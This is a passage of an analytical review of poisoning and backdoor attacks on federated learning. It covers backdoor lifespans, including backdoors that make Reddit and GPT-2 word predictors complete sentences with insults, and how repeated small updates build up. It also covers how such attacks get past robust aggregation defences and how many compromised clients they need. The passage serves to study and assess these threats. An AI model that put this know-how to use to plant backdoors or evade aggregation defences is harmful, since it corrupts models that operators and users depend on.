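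Their own attack, Neurotoxin, confines the malicious update to parameters that honest clients have recently changed little, so that honest training is least likely to overwrite the backdoor. The next table gives the backdoor's lifespan, in rounds, in a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. The attacker wanted the predictor to complete sentences about certain people or places with an insult. In each cell, the first number is for an ordinary backdoor attack and the second for Neurotoxin.

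| Subject of the sentence | AttackNum 40 | AttackNum 60 | AttackNum 80 | AttackNum 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of a given nationality | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| People of a given skin colour | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads in a given place | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

Neurotoxin lasted longer in every case, but the number of attacked rounds mattered about as much. Going from 40 to 100 rounds made the ordinary attack last five to nine times as long. This attack had already reached 100% backdoor accuracy with 40 rounds, so the additional rounds presumably pushed the model further past the point where the backdoor begins to work, like the move to 8.0 in the running example.

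None of these figures describes a single-shot attack, because the experiments used at least 40 attacked rounds. The server also clipped the norm of every update, so the attackers could not use model replacement and had to build up the backdoor gradually. It would be wrong to extrapolate the table to one attacked round or to apply it to a server without clipping.

An attacker can't avoid all the parameters that honest clients use, because the backdoor needs some of them too. When Neurotoxin avoided 45% of the parameters, its lifespan fell to between 1 and 16 rounds, far below that of the ordinary attack. Lifespan also depends on the type of model. After 40 attacked rounds, a backdoor in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, was much harder to erase than one in an LSTM, an older kind of network. If this holds for larger language models, lifespans measured on small networks will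 underestimate how long backdoors last in them.

### Durability tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks have lasted far longer, though again only after many attacked rounds. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients, selected at random, attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. The backdoor's success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, essentially until the experiment ended at round 3,000, so its full lifespan is unknown. All but one of the older attacks in the comparison faded rapidly.

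*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the attackers after 400 rounds on CIFAR-10. Under a defence designed to filter out backdoors, their backdoor stayed effective for over 1,000 more rounds, while Neurotoxin and a simpler attack gradually declined. Their attack adjusts the trigger during training so that the model's response to it differs as much as possible from its normal response. A trigger optimised this way might also fool a model that nobody had poisoned. Wang and colleagues argue that theirs works differently from ordinary adversarial noise, but some of the persistence could still come from the trigger and not from anything planted in the model.

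In a smaller test, *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agencies that jointly train a model to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency, which held 38% of the clients' videos, taught the model to treat such events as normal when the scene was dark. It attacked for about 30 rounds, either continuously or intermittently, and honest training then continued for 919 rounds.

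Under FedAvg, the attack success rate fell below 40% for good within about 20 rounds. It took much longer to settle below 25%, on average 120 rounds after intermittent attacks and 82 after continuous ones. Under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages client models from moving far from the global model, it took longer after continuous attacks (136 rounds) than after intermittent ones (119). In two of the 20 configurations, the success rate never settled below 20%.

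This slow tail differs greatly from a constant 5% decay, but it is hard to interpret. Kaur and colleagues count every dark scene that the model wrongly labels as normal, and even a clean model would mislabel some. A residual rate of 20% or 25% may therefore include many ordinary mistakes. Their two measures of persistence also disagree. Under FedAvg, the success rate after intermittent attacks was at or above 25% in an average of 336 rounds, yet it reportedly took only 120 rounds to settle below that level.

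### Does a damaged model recover?

Honest clients often repair the damage from an untargeted attack faster than they erase a backdoor, because the attack lowers accuracy on the very task they are training. In a backdoor experiment by Xie and colleagues, the attackers trained only on poisoned images and submitted several scaled-up updates, which also severely reduced the global model's ordinary accuracy. Accuracy recovered after 40 rounds on Tiny-ImageNet and after 90 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the easiest of the three tasks, the model answered "2" to every image, and its accuracy stayed at about 10% in the following rounds. Although this experiment didn't test a single untargeted attack, it shows that honest training doesn't always undo severe damage.

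Milder damage may not last, even after a long attack. *Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2022) studied a system in which nearby devices exchange models directly, without a server. An attacker sent out poisoned models from epoch 500 to 2,000. Before the attack, the devices' models had accuracies of about 0.88 to 0.92, and 500 epochs after it ended they had 0.91 to 0.95. The paper suggests that the disturbance may have helped the models find a better solution, but a simpler explanation is that they had trained for another 2,000 epochs.

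An operator can repair the model without waiting for honest training to do so. Restoring a saved copy works after a sudden collapse, but a backdoor causes no such collapse, so it is harder to know which copy is clean. *FedRecover* (2022) proposes removing the malicious clients and training a new model, using stored global models and client updates to reduce the work. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) tries to remove the malicious clients' influence without retraining from scratch. Both methods require the server to identify the attackers first, and FedRecover also needs a record of each client's updates, which a server that uses secure aggregation does not have.

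## What does attacking in every round add?

Honest training gradually removes the effect of an attack. An attacker who sends another malicious update before that effect is gone can add to what remains. Small updates can therefore build up to a change that none of them could make alone, even when the server prevents model replacement by limiting update size. This works only if the updates move the model in the same direction and arrive faster than honest training removes their effects.

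### How small pushes add up

Suppose the server in the running example lets each client change the parameter by at most 1.0. The attacker still wants to move the model from 2.0 to 5.0, a displacement of 3.0, and honest training still removes 5% of the displacement in each round. A compromised client that sends 1.0 every time has a tenth of the weight, so it adds 0.1 per round. If the displacement is d after one round, then after the next it is:

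0.95 d + 0.1

When one compromised client attacks in every round, the displacement goes from 0.1 to 0.195 and then to 0.285. Honest training removes more as the displacement grows. At 2.0 it removes the same 0.1 that the attacker adds, so the displacement can't get past 2.0, however long the attack goes on. Three compromised clients add 0.3 per round, and the displacement passes 3.0 in round 14.

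| Compromised clients in every round | Added per round | Displacement levels off at | Passes 3.0 in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.1 | 2.0 | never |
| two | 0.2 | 4.0 | 28 |
| three | 0.3 | 6.0 | 14 |
| five | 0.5 | 10.0 | 7 |

The displacement levels off at the amount added per round divided by the fraction removed per round. This creates a threshold number of malicious clients, below which the attacker gains nothing from more rounds and above which additional clients reduce the number of rounds needed.

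The threshold depends on how fast honest training undoes the change. If honest training removed only 1% of the change per round, one client would be enough, passing 3.0 in round 36. Honest training barely weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger, so a single persistent client may well be able to plant one. The example also keeps the 5% fixed, although each additional attacker in a round leaves one fewer honest client to repair the damage.

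A lower server learning rate slows both the attack and the recovery. At a rate of 0.1 instead of 1, three clients would add 0.03 per round and honest training would remove 0.5%. The displacement would still level off at 6.0, but would take 139 rounds to pass 3.0. Dao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the rate. A higher rate made a backdoor more successful during the attack, but the backdoor faded sooner afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, it became effective slowly and lasted longer.

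*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attacks by a single malicious client that did not scale its updates. Each update moved the global model only about a hundredth of the way to the attacker's model. After one round, the backdoor worked on less than 3% of the trigger images in each of four datasets. After 200 rounds, it worked on 86% of them on CIFAR-10 and on 94% to 99% on the other three.

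### Pushes that cancel

A client that sent 1.0 in one round and −1.0 in the next would achieve almost nothing, because the model would move only about 0.05 above and below 2.0. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that older untargeted attacks partly cancel themselves out in this way.

They tested two such attacks on MNIST, with a server that used the trimmed mean. For each round, they measured what they called the flipping rate, the share of parameters that a malicious update pushed in the opposite direction from the round before. Choosing every direction by coin toss would give a rate of 50%.

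For MPAF, an attack that drags the global model towards a random one, the flipping rate was always above 35%. The Fang attack is designed to do as much damage as possible in each round separately. Its flipping rate stayed around 10% for almost the first 1,000 rounds, while the model made many errors. The rate then rose quickly, exceeding 40% for about the last 1,500 rounds, and the model became accurate again. If flips were independent, the attack would push a parameter the same way for an average of ten rounds at a rate of 10%, and two and a half rounds at 40%.

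The Fang attack probably becomes less consistent because the honest updates do. Early in training, honest updates have a steady direction that an attacker can oppose round after round. Near convergence, they mostly reflect noise, so the most damaging direction keeps changing.

Xie, Fang and Gong then built an attack that chooses a random direction for each parameter and keeps it in every round. The attacker controlled only fake clients and knew neither the honest updates nor the server's defence. There were 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, a sixth of the total, and the server selected 10% of all clients per round. The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits that the final model misclassified. Random guessing would misclassify 90%.

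| Aggregation | How it works | No attack | Fang | MPAF | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | averages all updates | 2.1 | 13.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | keeps updates that lie close to others | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | takes the middle value of each parameter | 4.7 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | drops the extremes of each parameter | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
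| Norm bound | clips long updates | 2.3 | 5.5 | 31.0 | 90.3 |
| FLTrust | compares updates with one from the server's own clean data | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| FLAME | filters and clips updates and adds noise | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 88.6 |
| FLCert | trains several models on groups of clients and lets them vote | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 88.1 |
| FLDetector | looks for clients whose updates don't fit their earlier ones | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 90.0 |

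Consistency across rounds added nothing against FedAvg, because MPAF's oversized updates were already enough to ruin the model. It helped when a defence limited what the attacker could do in each round.

Across five datasets, the consistent attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation rule, the model ended up about as bad as random guessing or worse. The smallest increase was on a dataset of shopping records, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28% under FLAME. On the same data, the Fang attack did more damage than the consistent attack against the trimmed mean, with an error rate of 70% compared with 54%.

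These comparisons don't isolate the effect of consistency, because the new attack also chooses the size of its updates carefully. But on CIFAR-10, a version that sent enormous updates in the same direction did about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and the norm bound. It did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which can discard whole updates.

A sixth of all clients is a large share, but Xie, Fang and Gong argue that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop far more cheaply than breaking into real ones. How many fake phones would get in depends on how the operator admits devices. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones still defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Changing the share of clients selected per round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. That fits the arithmetic above, in which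 the effect depends on the attackers' share of the weight rather than the size of the round.

Attackers can also cancel each other out within a round. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, simulated 100 clients training on Fashion-MNIST. The server used MUD-HoG, a defence meant to identify malicious clients from their past updates. With 10% of the clients malicious, accuracy stayed below 35% when one coordinator directed them all, but recovered to nearly 75% when three coordinators directed them independently. With 30% malicious, the model collapsed in both cases.

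### Shifts that no single round reveals

Replacing the average with a robust rule limits the damage in each round, but a small shift usually remains. Suppose eight honest clients send −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while two compromised clients each send 30. The average is 6.0, but the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is only 0.15. The median would be the same if the attackers sent 3,000, or if they sent 0.5, which hardly stands out from the honest updates. If the model shifts by 0.15 in every round and honest training removes 5% of the accumulated displacement each time, the displacement climbs towards 3.0, the full amount the attacker wants.

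Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that such shifts can do serious harm. They used 51 machines, called workers, with similar data, so the setting is closer to a data centre than to a network of phones. In every round, the corrupted workers moved every parameter away from the honest average by a small, fixed number of standard deviations.

On CIFAR-10, 20% of the workers were malicious and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The best accuracy without the attack was 59.6%. The attack reduced accuracy by 66% of that value under Krum, which uses only the update closest to its neighbours. The reduction was 52% under Bulyan, which combines Krum with the trimmed mean, 45% under the trimmed mean alone and 28% under plain averaging. Krum did worst because it often selected a malicious update and applied all of it. Even with 5% of the workers corrupted,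 accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes small shifts. In a similar test on MNIST, 24% of the workers shifted their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, which moves the average by only 0.36 standard deviations. This is no reason to prefer averaging, since one large update can still control the average.

The same approach planted backdoors. With 24% of the workers corrupted and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, a pixel pattern on CIFAR-10 images triggered the attacker's label 81% to 95% of the time under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under averaging. But in another MNIST test with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time under averaging.

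The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's update by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. They explain that honest workers disagree more on the harder task, which lets an attacker make larger changes. Data differ widely between phones or between hospitals, so an attacker could probably make even larger changes there.

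Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule that uses only the current round's updates has this weakness. An honest client's update is above the average in some rounds and below it in others, while this kind of attacker's is always on the same side. A server that tracked each client across rounds could detect the pattern. In a single round, the attack appears only as a few high values, which also occur by chance.

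Their theorem covers any rule whose result would stay the same if the clients' names were shuffled separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan are all of this type. Let δ be the share of malicious clients and σ² the limit on the variance of the honest gradients. Let μ measure the curvature of the loss, or roughly how strongly training pulls the model back to its best value. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the best possible loss by at least a constant times:

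δσ² / μ

More rounds of training do not reduce this error. As in the running example, the error grows with the share of attackers and shrinks when honest training corrects the model more strongly. It also grows with the variation among honest updates, because malicious updates can pass as part of that variation.

The theorem shows that a bad case exists for each rule, not that every model will be harmed. It proves only a lasting error, although Karimireddy and colleagues refer to eventual divergence in their abstract. The error becomes unbounded only as μ approaches zero. The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious clients. With natural logarithms, that is 32 clients for 1,000 rounds, so it does not apply to one or three persistent attackers. But in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, five malicious clients out of 25 significantly reduced accuracy under every robust rule tested.

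As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its updates. Their guarantee holds only if the same clients are malicious throughout. If the malicious clients can change from round to round, the error bound applies to every rule, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives an example with three clients, only one of which is malicious at any time. Training with momentum settled on a worse solution because the attacker switched between them.

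Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which would prevent an attacker from inventing new identities. Registration is easy with hospitals but helps less with phones, since the attacker can use a different phone each time.

### Every round, at random, or on and off

Pausing between attacks lets honest training undo some of the damage. In the running example, three clients that attack every other round barely bring the displacement to 3.0, after about 70 rounds, and it falls below 3.0 again in each idle round. If they attack every fourth round, the displacement never exceeds about 1.6. *POLAR* (2025) varied the attacker's participation from every round to every fifth round and reports that less frequent participation made the backdoor less successful for every attack tested.

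Pausing between attacks can still help an attacker if it makes them harder to notice. *Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers who alternate between honest and malicious behaviour. On MNIST, with 100 clients and ten per round, three attackers made five malicious contributions at intervals of three rounds. The backdoor's success rate quickly rose to 92% and settled at about 94%, while ordinary accuracy stayed stable. However, the server used plain FedAvg with no limit on update size, and MNIST is an easy task, so a few attacks could have a large effect.

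Some evidence suggests that the effects of intermittent attacks also last longer. In one comparison by Kaur and colleagues, the backdoor took 250 rounds to settle below a 25% success rate after intermittent poisoning, but 53 after continuous poisoning. They think gradual injection makes a backdoor more resistant to dilution. But their averages for FedAvg and FedProx show opposite effects, so this may not hold in general.

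When the server selects clients at random, the attacker doesn't control when compromised clients take part. If ten of 100 clients are compromised and the server picks ten per round, an average of one compromised client takes part per round, but about a third of rounds include none and 6% include three or more. Under averaging with the limit of 1.0, these variations mostly even out. The displacement would usually stay between 1.4 and 2.6, so the attacker would still fall short of 3.0.

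Variation in the share of attackers from round to round matters more when a defence tolerates only a certain share. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that random participation can produce rounds in which attackers exceed this limit, even if they are a small share of all clients. The defence's guarantee does not hold in those rounds.

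Neves (2025) compared persistent and random attackers in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*. In the tests below, the server selected ten of 1,000 clients per round, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The persistent attacker had one malicious client in every round and so sent 300 malicious updates. The random attackers controlled 1% or 3% of the clients, which works out to about 30 or 90 updates. In each cell, the first number is the highest backdoor accuracy in percent, and the second is the accuracy 600 rounds after the attack ended.

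| Backdoor | One client in every round | 1% of clients, at random | 3% of clients, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled as trucks (CIFAR-10) | 93.6 / 54.7 | 92.8 / 33.3 | 97.0 / 62.0 |
| Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks (CIFAR-10) | 100.0 / 96.3 | 99.0 / 90.8 | 100.0 / 98.0 |
| Sevens from old Swedish records labelled as ones (digits) | 96.0 / 50.8 | 83.0 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 58.2 |
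| Negative word completing a sentence about Athens (Reddit) | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

The 1% attacker sent a tenth as many malicious updates as the persistent attacker. It did nearly as well at first in most cases, but its backdoors tended to fade sooner. Most of the persistent attacker's updates were therefore not needed to plant the backdoor, though they helped to preserve it. Surprisingly, the 3% attacker usually matched or beat the persistent attacker with less than a third as many updates, for reasons that are unclear.

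Neves also tested a single compromised client out of 1,000, which the server selected only about 15 times in 1,000 rounds. Backdoor accuracy rose a little each time and fell in between, but by the end all three CIFAR-10 backdoors worked 79% to 97% of the time. If honest training had removed 5% of the backdoor per round, as in the running example, only about 3% of each attack's effect would have remained by the next attack. Honest training must therefore have removed these backdoors far more slowly.

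The third backdoor made this result easier to achieve. Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' data and had the attacker train the model to classify dogs as cats. A model that has never seen a dog might do that even without an attack, and in several tests of this backdoor, its accuracy was already above 60% when the attack began. The other two backdoors had no obvious advantage of this kind.

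Scaling the updates in a repeated attack reduces the number of rounds needed but can badly damage the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with eight attackers, each planting a different backdoor. Without scaling, the attackers needed at least 200 rounds to achieve high accuracy for most of the backdoors, and they failed altogether on Tiny-ImageNet. In the paper's "semi-multiple-shot" attack, they scaled their updates for 100 rounds and then stopped. The table gives average backdoor accuracy followed by ordinary accuracy, both in percent.

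| Dataset | Unscaled attack | Scaled attack, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.8 / 84.1 | 90.9 / 82.5 |
| MNIST | 84.8 / 98.0 | 90.1 / 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.8 / 76.2 | 9.0 / 19.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.0 / 38.3 | 0.0 / 14.0 |

On the two easy datasets, scaling gave slightly better backdoors in half the time, but on CIFAR-10 it destroyed both the backdoors and the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Eight attackers with different goals interfere with each other, so a group with a single goal might do better.

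A compromised institution doesn't need luck or scaled-up updates. In a test by Neves with 20 institutions, four of them malicious, two kinds of backdoor reached more than 90% accuracy during a 300-round attack. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested malicious institutions that attacked in every round while training models on graphs, such as the structures of molecules. Several institutions that each planted part of a trigger almost always did better than one that planted the whole trigger. But the group also had more weight in the average, so the result doesn't show that splitting the trigger helped.

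### When to start

Backdoor attackers usually do best to wait until the model has nearly converged, for the reasons given earlier. Neves waited, as did Nguyen and colleagues, who warn that planting backdoors from the first round can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and make it hard for the model to converge.

An untargeted attacker doesn't mind preventing convergence, so it may gain from starting in the first round. Shaaban and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on MNIST that started in round 1, 10, 20 or 30. Against the MUD-HoG defense, the attack that started in round 1 did the most damage, and accuracy fell below 10% when the share of malicious clients was high. They explain that MUD-HoG compares each client's updates with its earlier ones and has few earlier updates to use in the first rounds.

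Starting early gave the attackers a limited advantage, since accuracy stayed below 20% in all the runs plotted for this comparison, including those with later starts. This advantage also depends on the attackers staying until the end, because training by honest clients can often repair early damage after the attackers leave.

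## How does the damage change with the number of compromised clients?

An attacker who controls more phones can attack more rounds, and its updates carry more weight in rounds where the server picks several of those phones. An attacker who scales up its updates mainly needs to attack more rounds, while one who sends small updates also needs the extra weight.

### How often the server picks an attacker

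Suppose there are K clients, of which M are compromised, and the server picks m of them at random for each round. The number of attackers in a round, X, then follows what statisticians call a hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = x) = C(M, x) · C(K − M, m − x) / C(K, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If the population is much larger than the round, picking one client barely changes the odds for the next, and the simpler binomial distribution gives almost the same answer. Writing ε for the compromised share M/K, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is then:

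1 − (1 − ε)^m

If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 clients per round, the chance that a given round includes at least one attacker is about 0.5%. Over 1,000 rounds, the server makes 50,000 picks, and the chance that at least one of them is an attacker is 99.3%. The table gives the expected number of rounds out of 1,000 that include an attacker, assuming a large population of clients.

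| Compromised share | Clients per round | Rounds with at least one attacker | Rounds with an attacker majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 5 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 50 | 49 | practically none |
| 1% | 50 | 395 | practically none |
| 10% | 10 | 651 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 10 | 893 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 50 | practically all | 0.0005 |

Even in the first row, a single-shot attacker can expect to be selected about five times in 1,000 rounds, and it needs only one. But it cannot choose which rounds, and a backdoor planted early tends to disappear. The chance of being selected at least once in the last 100 rounds is 39%.

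A repeated attack with small updates has almost no chance of working in the first row's case, because the attackers' average share of the weight is 0.01%, however many clients the server picks per round. In the running example, where each client is limited to a change of 1.0 and honest training removes 5% of the displacement per round, the displacement would level off at about 0.002. The attackers would need 15% of the clients to reach a displacement of 3.0. If the backdoor has a very rare trigger, honest training could conceivably remove only 0.1% of the displacement per round, and the attackers would then need 0.3% of the clients.

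When the server picks more clients per round, a round is more likely to include an attacker but less likely to have an attacker majority. With 20% of clients compromised, attackers outnumber honest clients in about six rounds per 1,000 when the server picks ten clients, but only once in two million rounds when it picks 50. If there are only 100 clients in total, the rate for rounds of ten falls to about four per 1,000, because each attacker picked leaves fewer to pick. Majorities matter mainly when the server uses a median or a similar rule, since an attacker can control a plain average without one.

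In cross-silo learning, every institution takes part in every round, so the number of attackers per round does not vary by chance. If ten hospitals count equally and one is compromised, the attacker has 10% of the weight in every round. That is a thousand times the share in the first row of the table, and it is the smallest share possible here, because the attacker must compromise at least one whole hospital. If two hospitals are compromised, every round includes exactly two attackers. A defence that tolerates two will therefore never face too many, but one that tolerates only one will face too many in every round.

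### Backdoors from a handful of clients

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the average backdoor accuracy of their repeated attack over 100 rounds for different shares of compromised clients. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients compromised worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. There were 100 clients, so 1% was a single client, which the server picked about once every ten rounds.

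On the Reddit word-prediction task, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the users (eight of 83,293) reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, while the model predicted only about 20% of ordinary next words correctly. With 100 users per round, the server would pick one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the average depends heavily on when that attack happens. If the backdoor worked perfectly from the first attack and never faded, its expected average accuracy over the 100 rounds would be about 36%. A single early pick could explain why the measured accuracy was higher.

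It is unclear how many clients a data poisoner would need for the same effect, because the paper gives two figures: 400 participants (about 0.5% of users) in the introduction and roughly 2,080 (2.5%) in the results section. Model replacement therefore reduces the number of clients needed by a factor of either 50 or 260. Both figures support the paper's main point, but anyone who quotes the comparison should say which one they are using.

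More compromised clients help this attack only up to a point, because they increase the number of attacked rounds without making any single attack stronger. Once the backdoor works nearly all the time, further attacks only keep it from fading. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of participants can keep the backdoor working without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy.

Sun and colleagues came to a less alarming conclusion, that an attacker needs a large number of compromised clients for reasonable success. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one client per person and 30 clients per round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. The backdoor worked much better with 3.3% of the clients compromised (about 112) than with 0.33% (about 11), and they conclude that the attack weakens once the share falls below 1%. They compared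 only these two shares, so the results don't show where between them the attack begins to fail.

Sun and colleagues needed hundreds of times the share of compromised clients that was enough on Reddit, probably mainly because of the honest clients' data. Few if any Reddit users would have typed the trigger sentence, whereas Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the sevens under attack. Each honest round could then repair some of the damage, and an attacker who appeared only in every tenth round had to start again from a partly repaired model. The choice of target also matters. The attack became harder as the attackers went from targeting the sevens of ten people to those of 50, whose handwriting varied more.

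In the same experiments, attackers on a fixed schedule did slightly better than randomly selected ones, which the selection formula may explain. With 3.3% of clients compromised, the schedule puts one attacker in every round, while random selection leaves 37% of rounds without any and wastes the extra attackers in the 26% that have two or more. At 0.33%, the difference almost disappears, because random selection puts attackers in 9.4% of rounds and the schedule in 10%. Fixed schedules are common in experiments because their curves are easier to read, but they slightly exaggerate the threat when a larger share of clients is compromised.

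Wang and colleagues' backdoor, which uses a trigger that adapts during training, also needs few compromised clients. They simulated 200 clients, with ten participating in each round. On Tiny-ImageNet, the backdoor already worked well with 10% of the clients compromised. With 15% and 25%, its accuracy quickly approached 100% and stayed there, and ordinary accuracy remained stable throughout. The backdoor also lasted longer when more clients were compromised. On CIFAR-10 and two datasets of written reviews, compromising 5% of the clients was enough for a high success rate.

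However, the range of 5% to 25% is too high to show where the attack stops working. In another of their experiments, a single compromised client took part in every tenth round for 200 rounds. It supplied 20 of the 2,000 updates, or 1%, and the backdoor still reached a success rate of about 96% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on Tiny-ImageNet. Going from 10% to 25% therefore mostly shows how much faster the attack succeeds. If part of the effect comes from a trigger that would fool even a clean model, that part would not depend on the number of attackers.

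Wang and colleagues conclude that above a small threshold of compromised clients, the backdoor becomes "effectively irreversible" under standard aggregation. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that the backdoor lasted through the rounds they ran.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues noted that research on untargeted attacks usually assumed 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. They consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to compromise 250 million phones to reach 25%. Even 0.1% would be a million phones, and 0.01% would be 100,000.

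Shejwalkar and colleagues base the lower figure on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their protections, rent an undetected network of hacked devices, or compromise a popular app. Buying 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million in hardware alone. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and Google's device integrity checks, and might need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They point out that people with such access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Someone able to reach 10% or more of the clients, such as an insider at the company that makes the app, could probably take over the server as well.

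This argument is persuasive for a large company's keyboard, but it gives an order of magnitude at best. The limits come from surveys and discussions among practitioners because there is no record of real attacks. They also wouldn't deter every attacker, since a government might well spend $2.5 million to influence what a billion people type.

### What 0.01% did to a plain average

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three tasks: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and shopping records. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging, in percent:

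| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures in the results section differ from those in the first row. The results section gives an accuracy of 82.3% without an attack, and losses of about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning. The introduction instead gives losses of two points from data poisoning and ten from model poisoning, so the two sections differ on which attack does more damage. The discrepancy affects the paper's headline claim that plain averaging is robust, which would be hard to defend if one client in 10,000 could cause a ten-point loss.

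The paper also doesn't explain how its experiments represented 0.01% of clients. That share is 3.4 of the 34,000 FEMNIST clients, but only half a client out of the 5,000 with shopping records and a tenth of a client out of the 1,000 with CIFAR-10 images. Perhaps each pick had a 0.01% chance of producing an attacker. An average of 2.5 attackers would then have appeared over the whole of training on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10, and 1.25 on the shopping records. About 8% of runs on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10, and 29% on the shopping records, would have had no attacker.

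Scoring by the best accuracy in any round matters even more, because a single attacker is enough to stop the model from learning under plain averaging. Under the assumption above, this would have happened in about 92% of the FEMNIST runs, so most runs would have ended with a useless model even though the score fell by only a few points.

In this case, the score measures how far training had got before the first attack. A model learns most in its early rounds, so an attack halfway through counts as little damage on this scale. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 clients per round, the first attacker appears after about 200 rounds on average. With 0.1%, it appears after about 20, when the model has learned much less. The measured damage therefore rises gradually with the number of attackers, even though each attack is equally destructive.

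Even an operator who keeps the best version of the model would have to stop training or remove the attacker, because the next attack would come about 200 rounds later. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that picking more clients per round made this attack more damaging, but made no noticeable difference with most other combinations of attack and aggregation rule.

### Robust rules, oversized datasets and hospitals

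The evidence is much stronger for servers with some protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. At the shares of compromised clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point on any task. Even with 1% of clients compromised, most losses stayed below one point. The scoring is less of a problem here because these rules prevent one client from wrecking the model in a single round.

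The same paper also tests whether a slow attack would eventually succeed, using 5,000 rounds of training with 0.1% of clients compromised and its strongest attack against each rule. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy rose over the run. With norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than 5%. With 50 clients per round, attackers would appear in about 240 of the 5,000 rounds, which leaves about 20 rounds of honest training between attacks. In the running example, the average displacement with 0.1% of clients compromised stays at only 0.02 however long the attack continues.

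All of this concerns untargeted attacks, which have to overcome honest training on the main task, whereas a backdoor may rely on inputs that no honest client has. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard 0.01% of clients as the realistic limit for compromise, and the same share was enough to plant the Reddit backdoor on an unprotected server.

The damage from data poisoning depended on the size of the malicious datasets as well as the number of compromised clients. The five-point loss on FEMNIST involved clients with 20,000 mislabelled images each, 1,000 times the honest average of about 20. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average the most a phone could process. Within that limit, the effect was negligible even with 10% of clients compromised, so a simple cap on dataset size would be an effective defence against this attack. Their numbers conflict here too, because another part of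 the paper describes the effect of datasets 1,000 times the average as negligible for shares of compromised clients up to 1%.

For hospitals and banks, they counted compromised users instead of compromised institutions. In their simulation, 50 institutions trained on data from many people, some of whom supplied mislabelled records. These records had almost no effect under plain averaging, whether they were spread evenly over the institutions or concentrated in a few. The result is reassuring for a hospital worried about false entries from patients, but it does not cover an attacker inside the hospital's own systems, a threat they excluded as impractical.

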